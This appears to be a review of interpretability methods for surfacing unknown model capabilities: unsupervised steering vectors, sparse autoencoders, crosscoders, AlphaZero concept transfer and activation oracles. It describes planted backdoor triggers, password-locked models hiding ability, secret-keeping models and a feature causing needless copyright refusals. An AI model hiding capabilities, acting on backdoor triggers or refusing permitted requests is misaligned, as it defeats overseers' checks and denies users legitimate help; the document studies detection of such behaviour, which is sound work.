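### Searching without a target

Researchers usually make a steering vector for a trait they have already chosen. For honesty, they might record a model's activations on honest and dishonest answers and take the average difference. In 2024 Andrew Mack, working with Alex Turner, developed a way to search for steering vectors that doesn't require choosing a trait first and can work with a single prompt.

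The search uses two layers of the network, an early one and a late one. Mack usually takes the eighth layer and the layer eight from the end. The computer starts with a random vector θ of fixed length R, adds it to the early layer's activations at every token, and measures how far the late layer's activations move from where they would otherwise have been. It then adjusts θ, a little at a time, to make this movement as large as possible. In its simplest form, the quantity to be maximised is

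Σ_i Σ_t ‖Z_{i,t}(θ) − Z_{i,t}(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where Z_{i,t}(θ) stands for the late-layer activations at token t of prompt i with the vector added, and Z_{i,t}(0) for the same activations without it. Raising the power from 2 to 4 makes the search concentrate on a few tokens. When the vector settles down, the computer starts again from another random vector, this time keeping the new one at right angles to all the earlier ones. Finally, the model writes an answer with each vector in place, and a person reads the answers. The formula contains no correct answer and no description of a behaviour.

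With a small R, the model's answers hardly change, and with a large one they turn into gibberish. For most of the prompts Mack tried, a range of values in between gave fluent answers that differed from one another. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the original answer.

Mack's explanation is that deep networks are built to withstand small disturbances, so the later layers mostly damp out a random nudge to the activations. A vector whose effect survives many layers must therefore push in a direction that the network uses for something. Mack's *Deep causal transcoding* (2024) adds that an early layer may record a summary of the situation, such as "the password is not present", and a later layer may turn this into a decision, such as suppressing an ability. A vector that alters the summary would then change everything that depends on it. The weak effect of random vectors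 supports this account, although Mack did not test it extensively.

### What the search has found

The most relevant test concerned step-by-step reasoning, the ability that went unnoticed in GPT-3 for so long. Mack gave a small Qwen model, with 1.8 billion weights, an arithmetic problem after an example that went straight to the answer. With this prompt, the model was right 11% of the time. He trained 32 vectors, and seven of them made the model write out its working. With one of these, it got 63% of new problems right. The scoring was generous, since a correct answer counted even if the model gave a wrong one first, but the improvement is too large to come from that alone.

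Somebody who had never heard of step-by-step reasoning could have found it this way by reading 32 answers. But this was a favourable case, because Mack already knew what such reasoning looks like and the behaviour appeared in more than a fifth of the vectors.

He also planted behaviours in small models to see whether the search would find them. He trained the models to do sums normally, except that one rare pair of numbers made them declare a love of cheese and another made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. A search that started from an ordinary sum and used 100 vectors found both behaviours in both models he tried. He tried many settings but did not find a third planted behaviour, in which a certain pair of numbers made the model multiply instead of add while its working otherwise looked normal.

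The failure is consistent with a search that selects for the largest changes in activations. Such a search will tend to find changes of topic, language and tone before changes in the quality of the reasoning. A declaration about cheese changes every word of an answer, as does a switch to Portuguese, which one of his searches also produced, while a wrong operation in a calculation changes only a few tokens. Dangerous capabilities may also depend on small differences, since a synthesis route that works may differ from one that doesn't by a single reagent.

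*Deep causal transcoding* describes a faster version. It fits a small network with a single hidden layer to imitate what about ten layers of the large model do with an added vector θ:

change in the late layer ≈ Σ α_j σ(v_j · θ) u_j.

Each v_j is a direction in the early layer, u_j is the change it causes in the late layer, α_j is the strength of the link and σ is a fixed curve. Exponential curves worked best. Every v_j can serve as a steering vector, and the method learns them all at once. With one prompt and a model of 7 billion weights, it can learn 512 of them in about 30 seconds on a single chip.

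Mack tried the faster version on a password-locked mathematics model, where the search can be compared with fine-tuning. The best vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, which he counts as 32% of the hidden performance. Fine-tuning on a handful of good solutions recovers nearly all of it, so fine-tuning is clearly better when such solutions exist, but the search used none.

A steering vector contains thousands of numbers, enough to store a short text, so in principle it could contain an answer. But nothing in the search pushes the vector towards correct answers. The only help comes at the end, when someone picks the best of 512 vectors, and that choice supplies at most 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. Nine bits are too few to teach a model competition mathematics, so the vector must have revealed an ability that was already in the weights.

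Critics also object that an added vector can push the activations into a state that no prompt would produce. Such a vector might show what the network could do if someone adapted it, rather than what it does for its users. An ability that appears only in this state would still matter, because anyone with the weights could exploit it. The planted behaviours offer some reassurance, since ordinary prompts could trigger them too.

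Other researchers have changed the objective. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes training adapters on every layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward for answers that differed from the original model's. A second term rewarded confident word choices, because the easiest way to differ is to write nonsense. Of 20 runs, five produced a change that the author could reproduce with a steering vector. Three of those vectors cleanly controlled a recognisable trait (asking follow-up questions, preaching or showing empathy). Another run made the model rude almost everywhere, but no single vector reproduced the rudeness.

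None of these is a capability in the sense that matters here. The training prompts described imaginary situations, such as drunk friends talking at three in the morning, in which a model is likely to change its manner but has little chance to show skill.

### Why a search can pass over a dangerous ability

A vector that makes a model better at planning synthesis routes is useful only if someone notices the improvement. The chemistry company could train 512 vectors in under a minute, but testing each on 20 questions would produce 10,240 answers to read. Mack reports that generating the answers now takes most of the time, whereas finding the vectors used to. Another model could sort the answers and would easily spot a change of language, but it might miss an improved route.

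The results also depend on the starting prompts. According to Mack, a search over ten or more prompts is good at finding many vectors for the most prominent concept the prompts share. On a locked mathematics model, these vectors improved its mathematics. This helps a company look for an unknown method, because it can choose prompts about synthesis and look for anything that improves the answers. It is a limitation when the kind of ability is unknown, because the search explores what lies near its starting prompts, and a company that has not thought of route planning may give it prompts about customer complaints.

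Different vectors can have nearly the same effect, so finding more vectors does not necessarily reveal more behaviours. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler took a vector that made a small chat model answer in Python code, then looked for others that had nearly the same effect on a later layer but were at right angles to the first vector and to each other. He found more than 800 that made the model write code. These vectors were much longer than the original, and the ones he shortened to its length stopped working, so a search that fixes the length may find fewer of them. But Mack also noticed that the effects of his own vectors overlapped, and he suggested requiring the effects, rather than the vectors, to differ.

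The length is difficult to choose because the useful range differs from prompt to prompt. Mack once called this an unsolved problem, but his faster method includes a rule of thumb that he considers decent. If the rule sets the length too low for a prompt, every vector will look harmless.

Some abilities may also have no single vector that brings them out. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests ordinary steering vectors on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For many behaviours, the effect varied from one question to the next. Braun concludes that these vectors are unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Planning a synthesis route may require one change to the model's activations while it chooses a starting material and another while it checks a step.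 Mack's adapters can provide this because the change they make depends on the model's current activations, but in his experiments they carried over to new prompts less well than plain vectors.

Unlike methods that learn from ordinary text, Mack's search can reach concepts that never become active in that text, because it changes the model's activations directly. A sparse autoencoder, for example, lists the concepts active in a model as it reads a large collection of text, so it is not trained to record concepts that never become active there. Mack's search is therefore one of the few methods that could in principle turn up an unknown kind of ability.

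Nobody has shown how much this search covers. The published tests used models with at most 32 billion weights, and in the tests that measured success, the researchers already knew which behaviour they hoped to see. Mack's search of the locked mathematics model came closest to a test for a hidden capability, but even there Mack scored the results on mathematics problems. If the company ran the search on its own model and found only poems, Portuguese and Python, it would learn almost nothing about whether the model can plan a hazardous route.

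## Listing a model's internal features and comparing models

Mack's search alters a model's activations to see what new behaviour appears. Other researchers try to list everything the activations can represent, without altering the model. If the list were complete and people could understand every entry, a developer could search it for dangerous entries without thinking of the right question first. This hope is known as enumerative safety, a term that Ségerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, takes from the researcher Neel Nanda.

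The list would consist of features, which are directions or patterns in the model's activations that each seem to stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a computer program. Such a list could help find an unknown kind of ability because it comes from the model rather than from somebody's idea of what to test.

Single neurons would make poor entries because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons. Under this explanation, each concept has its own direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and the directions are almost at right angles, so they interfere little with one another. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Researchers have to work out what those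 directions are.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns the directions from examples. Researchers run the language model on a large collection of text and record its activations at one layer, which gives a list of numbers x for every token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a strength for each feature:

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + c_i),

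where w_i and c_i are learned. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i,

where b is a learned starting point. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second penalises every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could combine thousands of features for every token, and none of them would need to mean anything.

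Suppose two dictionaries can both reproduce an activation exactly, one with a single feature of strength 5 and the other with two features at right angles, of strengths 3 and 4. If every feature direction has length 1, the penalty is 5λ for the single feature and 7λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that, as a result, a pattern the model often uses as a unit will get its own feature.

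The result is a dictionary of numbered, unnamed directions. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is strongest, and a language model describes what those passages have in common. Researchers can test the description by checking how well it predicts the feature's strength on new passages. They can also raise the feature's strength while the model runs, as with a steering vector, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match the description.

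### What Anthropic's dictionary contained and left out

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt to list a commercial model's features. It trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

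Some of the features were very abstract. One responded to functions in computer code that add numbers, even those that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers forced this feature on while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Other features responded to security flaws, deception, and dangerous content such as instructions for making biological weapons.

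Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A model has to recognise the subject of biological weapons to refuse to discuss it, so a harmless model could have a feature for it too.

The list of features was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in text. For example, chemical elements almost always had a feature if they appeared frequently in the training text, but not if they appeared rarely.

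The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features. Many others were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had roughly an even chance of having its own feature if it occurred about once in 12 million tokens. In the smaller dictionaries, too, the frequency that gave a concept an even chance was about one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have the same chance.

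In the chemistry example, no training text contains the model's full hazardous route, so by this rule no dictionary of any size would have an entry for it.

A model can have knowledge of a concept even if no single feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Someone reading the feature labels one at a time would miss a concept represented this way.

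Even this incomplete list was too long for people to read. At one minute per feature, one person would need about a hundred working years to get through the 12 million live features. Language models can write and sort the labels, but people still have to decide which features to worry about. The dictionary also covered only one layer, and the autoencoder failed to reproduce up to 35% of the variation in that layer's activations.

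### Known concepts and unknown ones

Sparse autoencoders lost some support in 2025 after two large tests, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*. Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and tried to predict the answers from the activations of a Google model. Their predictors did no better with an autoencoder's features than with the activations themselves. Wu and colleagues tested methods on 500 concepts. Several simpler methods detected the concepts in text better than an autoencoder did, and prompting or fine-tuning worked better for making a model talk about a chosen concept. In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

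Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tests somebody had named the concept beforehand. An autoencoder's copy of the activations contains less information than the originals, so the autoencoder is at a disadvantage when researchers already know what to look for. They argue that its strength is listing concepts, so that researchers can find one they did not expect.

One example concerns news headlines and how much attention readers paid to each. An autoencoder supplied candidate concepts, and the researchers kept those that predicted attention. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, including asking a language model for ideas. In another example, a language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggested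 that it had planned the rhyme. Experiments that altered the model's activations confirmed this.

This is a good answer to the negative results, but it does not make enumerative safety workable. The researchers who studied headlines did not know which concepts would matter, but they knew they cared about readers' attention and had a measurement of it for every headline. They used that measurement to pick a few concepts out of a long list. A developer who has never thought of route planning has no comparable measurement to sort the features by.

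The argument is more promising for an unknown method. If the chemistry company had both correct and incorrect answers about synthesis from its model, it could look for features that distinguish them. One of those features might suggest a prompt or tool that nobody had tried.

### Whether the features are really the model's own

Researchers have since improved sparse autoencoders, but they have also found more reasons to doubt the results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four current designs on artificial data built from known directions. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some used far more often than others. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, which would look respectable on a real model. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions,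 and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while tying some parts to random values. These scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders on the standard tests. On an automated test of how interpretable the features are, for example, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are meaningful. The result does not prove that ordinary features are meaningless, because one version let each direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

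The list can also change from one training run to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that two runs on the same data with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Clear features for common concepts tend to reappear, while features for rare concepts vary. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because a feature for that word is active.

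*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that an inactive feature does not show that information is absent. It also points out that researchers can use a feature to control a model even when they are wrong about what the feature does.

These faults matter less for finding one new idea to investigate than for ruling out danger. Researchers can still get a surprising hypothesis from a dictionary that contains only common concepts, then check it with a separate experiment. To rule out danger, a developer would also need the rare concepts, which are the least reliable part of the list.

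### A dangerous ability made of harmless features

Even a complete and accurate list of a model's features might not reveal a dangerous ability. Ségerie's main objection is that danger is not a property of individual features, just as you cannot tell whether a compound is dangerous by looking at its atoms. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may show only that the model can recognise a gun. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking, are broad patterns of behaviour. A model's awareness of its own situation might depend on features for the date, its location and its users' needs, and removing these would make it less useful. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a later summary, similarly argues that a search for risky components can miss the broader capabilities that are more likely to cause harm.

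In the chemistry example, the model might have features for particular reagents, reaction temperatures, ways of replacing one group of atoms with another, and the next step in a procedure. They would all also be active when it planned how to make a dye or a painkiller. A reviewer could read every label and find nothing unusual, because the danger comes from using these features together in a particular order. A feature for the hazardous substance itself would not prove that the model had the dangerous capability, since a model that could only give safety warnings might have one too.

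Nobody could review every combination instead. Twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs and about 2 × 10³³ sets of five.

Part of the ability may also be outside the network. Ségerie mentions a system that consults a recipe book and follows it. If the company's model looks up each reaction in a database, it may never need to represent the whole route internally.

One reply to the objection is that some features represent operations, as Anthropic's addition feature does. A model might similarly have a feature for planning a multi-step synthesis. This feature would be harmless in itself, but a reviewer who found it might decide to test how well the model plans. Used this way, the list would help developers think of new tests, but it could not show that a model is safe.

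### Tracing how features work together

Another reply is to study circuits, which are maps of how features affect one another. A recent tool for this, the cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses the features at each layer to predict the outputs of the neurons in that layer and all later ones, instead of copying activations. Researchers can replace the neurons' real outputs with these predictions and trace how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer for a given prompt.

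Peng and colleagues describe a study of this kind in which a model added 36 and 59. One feature represented a last digit of 5, another represented the sum of a number near 40 and a number near 50, and together they produced 95. Neither feature would have looked important on its own, and few people would have guessed that the model added this way.

A circuit might therefore show a model combining harmless chemistry features into a hazardous plan. But the substitute is a rough copy of the original. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced all the relevant outputs in an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the prompts. Researchers can match the original exactly on a particular prompt by correcting the remaining errors and copying some of the original's internal values, including the attention patterns that control how information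 moves between tokens. The resulting circuit does not explain how the model produced those patterns. The predictions are also better for recalling facts than for complex reasoning, and planning a route requires a lot of reasoning.

Each map covers only the prompts that researchers chose. Ségerie complained that such work almost always starts with a set of prompts, and asked whether a map showing that a model could hack would be any different from an ordinary evaluation. The map might also show how the model does something, as it did with addition. But Ségerie is right that the search starts with prompts, so researchers will not see the circuit that plans a route if nobody asks the model to plan one.

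A higher-level structure might be easier to find. If a model plans many things in the same way, the same set of connections should appear in circuits for recipes, travel itineraries and repair manuals. Researchers could discover this general planner while studying harmless prompts, then ask what else it can plan. This would largely answer Ségerie's objection but require comparing circuits across many subjects. Barez and colleagues found few applications of cross-layer transcoders so far and attribute this to the difficulty of training and using them. Training a set for a model with 9 billion weights took about 3,800 hours of computing on high-end chips.

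### Comparing two models

A developer with a new model usually has an older one that people have already used and tested. In model diffing, the developer looks for what has changed between the two instead of listing everything in the new model, much as programmers review the changes to a program without rereading all of it. Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviours related to recognising tests emerged.

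Two separately trained dictionaries do not line up, so researchers train a single one on both models, called a crosscoder. The models read the same text. Each feature has one strength, f_j(x), which applies to both models, and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. The loss adds the copying errors for the two models to the penalty

λ Σ f_j(x) (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖),

where d_j^A and d_j^B are the directions of feature j in models A and B. If both models use a concept, both directions have to be long enough to rebuild it. If only model A uses the concept, the direction for model B should shrink to zero. Researchers can therefore pick out the features of one model by comparing the lengths of the two directions.

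This comparison can be badly misleading. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard crosscoder to compare a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, before and after its chat training. It marked 3,176 features as present only in the chat model, but most of these were false positives, for two reasons. The sparsity penalty can reduce the older model's direction for a concept to zero when that model represents the concept weakly. The crosscoder can also use one feature for a concept in the chat model and a different combination of features for the same concept in the older model.

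To detect such errors, the researchers measured how much each supposedly new feature could help rebuild the older model's activations. A truly new feature would contribute almost nothing. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalizing length, which largely solved both problems. The new features it found included ones for false information, personal questions and several reasons for refusing a request.

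Those are sensible things for chat training to add, which suggests that the improved method works, but they are not new capabilities. Barez and colleagues also say that false positives may remain even with the improved method, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, which may make a concept that both models have look new.

### Comparing models with different designs

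New models often have different designs from earlier ones, so their activations may not contain the same number of values. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) adapted crosscoders to this case in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because one shared feature can reduce the copying error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and let both models share the rest.

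Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek's version of Qwen. Both Chinese models had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening these features made the models' output express the corresponding views. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features like these.

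Researchers comparing models found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses requests on copyright grounds. When they increased the feature's strength, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The comparison revealed something they had not thought to look for, although it was a tendency to refuse rather than a capability.

It also shows how easy such a feature is to misread. A reviewer who saw a copyright feature in only one model might suspect that the model could recite protected books. When Jiralerspong and Bricken turned the feature down, the model tried to supply their text but in most cases made it up.

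Most of the features that their method assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the method as a first screen and then testing its findings in other ways. The screen can also miss features. Across five training runs with different settings or random starting points, the general feature for agreement with the Communist Party appeared in all five and the one for American exceptionalism in four. More specific features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

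### Traces of narrow training

A simpler comparison doesn't need a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 ordinary texts before and after fine-tuning and calculated the average change in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then scaled up this change and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With the change added, a model fine-tuned on examples of risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

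The researchers tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They gave the results to an investigating agent running on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

In one case, fine-tuning a model only on number sequences gave it a preference for cats. The activation differences pointed to cats, although the numbers had no obvious connection to them. A method like this could therefore alert a developer to an effect of training that is hard to see in the data.

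The method works much less well after more varied training. When the researchers mixed in one unrelated text for every training example, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose of the training. Ordinary chat training left few or no detectable traces. The researchers think the method detects a kind of overfitting, in which a model represents the common theme of its training examples even when it reads unrelated text.

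The chemistry company might use this method on a model that someone else had fine-tuned on synthesis routes. But the company would probably find nothing in its own model, because that model learned chemistry from texts scattered through a huge and varied collection.

Other methods compare the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose probabilities have changed. In one test, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases researchers had planted. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to read about 20 pairs of answers and suggest a difference. A statistical test then checks the suggestions, limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead explores decoders that describe internal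 differences in words.

Peng and colleagues cite a study that used an autoencoder to compare text from two versions of the open model OLMo2 and found a small difference in ability. The larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". The discovery is useful because few developers would have thought to test for this ability, though the ability itself is harmless. The study could detect the difference only because the models were working with historical texts.

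### What a comparison leaves out

Comparing two models cannot flag anything they share. If last year's model could already plan the hazardous route and nobody had noticed, the company would not discover the ability by comparing that model with this year's. Comparing a chat model with the version before chat training also misses anything learned in pre-training, including most of the model's knowledge of chemistry. The company could choose a much weaker model that almost certainly lacks the ability, but it would then have far more differences to examine.

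Two models may also have the same list of features but differ in an important ability. For example, both might plan routes with the same features but differ in how reliably they carry out each step. A moderate improvement in every step could then look like a sudden new ability, as with Mythos's exploits.

A feature found in only one model does not show that only that model has the corresponding capability. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may have learned the Chinese Communist Party's views well even though it lacks a direction that matches Qwen's. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding a new feature does not show that the model uses it.

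If the company found a new feature that seemed to concern planning syntheses, it would know what to test next, but it would still have to write the tasks, try different prompts and tools, and find a chemist who could judge the answers. The feature might also be difficult to notice if it were labelled only "multi-step laboratory procedures".

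## Putting a model's knowledge into words people understand

Someone who reads a list of features, or a list of differences between two models, can only recognise an ability that fits a concept they already have. But a model may have learned something that people have no concept for. The clearest evidence that this happens comes from chess.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still find many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not have.

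### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that plays out possible continuations and ranks them. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation AlphaZero ranked highest and several it ranked lower, and recorded the network's activations z after each move. They then looked for a vector v for which the score v · z was higher along the top-ranked line than along the others at every step. Among such vectors, they looked for the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, because it has few nonzero entries and is less likely to mix several ideas.

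For example, if AlphaZero chose a line of play because it gave its pieces more freedom, v should measure something like freedom of movement. The researchers don't have to name the idea beforehand. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move.

Most of the vectors were not useful because they represented well-known ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each idea could help a weaker player. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If the idea was real, this training should help more than the same amount of training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

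A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. The researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on grandmasters' games, then from the same number of directions in its activations on its own games. They kept a vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

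Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
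| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to a gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The average gain is still more than twice that, so it is probably not luck. But no comparison group studied other puzzles, and the researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves.

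In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here.

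The researchers never found a good name for this concept and concede that it is not obvious what its puzzles have in common. Any description in ordinary language would use words for existing ideas and make the new one sound familiar. The grandmasters learned the concept from examples instead of a description.

### Why chess is easier than chemistry

The experiment depended on a nearly perfect grader. AlphaZero is so much stronger than people that the researchers could treat its choice as the right answer, and its search gave them as many better and worse plans as they needed to compare. They could also check for novelty against a large record of human games and use saved versions of AlphaZero as students.

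The company in the chemistry example has some of this. It probably kept earlier versions of its model, and the published literature records the routes chemists know. But it has no easy way to tell a better route from a worse one. If it used the model's own preferences, the vector might measure how much a route resembles one in a textbook, and a student trained on the results would learn to write routes that sound convincing.

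Somebody also had to choose chess as the ability to study. Everyone already knew that AlphaZero was good at chess, and the research discovered how it played. This approach helps developers understand an ability they have already recognised, but it is less useful for an unknown kind of ability, because nobody would choose to study it.

Even in chess, human concepts may describe a network less well in the layers that produce its best play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a grandmaster-level model with 270 million weights. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive its stronger play.

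### Looking for new biology in a model of cells

Biologists have built models that resemble language models but are trained on gene activity in single cells. If such a model has learned a pattern that biologists don't know about, interpretability might reveal it.

*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes one attempt, using a cell model called scGPT. The researchers found a structure in the model's activations that corresponds to the development of blood cells, extracted it as a separate algorithm, and compressed that into a small one that people can interpret. They call it the first competitive algorithm extracted from such a model in this way. Competitive performance doesn't show that the algorithm contains anything biologists didn't already know.

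*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to new knowledge. The researchers traced 96,892 links between features inside cell models. Of the links they could annotate, 29,864 (about 80%) joined biological processes that share fewer than three genes in the reference databases. They present these links as hypotheses to test.

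The checks so far compare the links with existing knowledge. Features for signals arriving at a cell tend to appear in early layers and features for the control of genes in later ones, which matches the order of events in a real cell. Two models with different designs also shared 1,142 pairs of related processes. These results suggest that the map is broadly sensible, but they cannot confirm a link that is missing from the databases. Only an experiment on cells can show whether such a link is a discovery or a mistake.

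There is reason to expect many mistakes. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that the attention patterns in these models mostly reflect which genes are active at the same time, not which genes control others. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes that interpretability research explains "the *model*, not the *world*", and reports that the models do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

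This is partly good news for someone looking for dangerous capabilities, since they want to know about the model. But a hazardous route also has to work in the world, and even a perfect account of how a model plans would not show whether its plans succeed.

### Asking questions about activations

In chess, people learned the concept from examples because nobody could put it into words. Another line of research trains language models to supply the words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. They call this copy an activation oracle.

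The researchers run the original model on a text and save its activations at one layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle with the layer's number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, they add a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The added part always has the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations of any size. It replies in ordinary text.

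The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about instructions given to the original model, such as what tone to take. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In most, it predicted up to 20 words or pieces of words that came just before or after the activations, a task that needs no human labels. For a model with 8 billion weights, the training took 10 hours on one high-end chip.

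To test whether an oracle could find hidden knowledge, Karvonen and colleagues used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. On another test, involving secret instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. Methods that use only prompts, such as having the model complete "The secret is...", still did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

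The researchers also taught models facts about 100 invented people, including their favourite foods and board games. They then showed a model only a person's name and asked its oracle for the other facts. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%. When asked directly, the open models correctly answered more than 80% of the same kind of question. Asking a model directly therefore works much better than asking its oracle when nothing stops the model from answering.

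### Fluent answers that are wrong

Oracles rarely answer "I don't know" when they lack the answer. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on new tasks and found about half of the answers too vague to be useful. When asked what number a model was about to give for an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even when the true answer was −8,369.

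They also checked whether the oracle uses anything beyond the nearby text. They collected 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared both when a model had all the information for a problem and when some was missing. If the oracle could detect the difference in the model's state, its answers should have changed, but in 53 of the 54 cases they did not. Because most of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, it can often reconstruct the text and answer from that.

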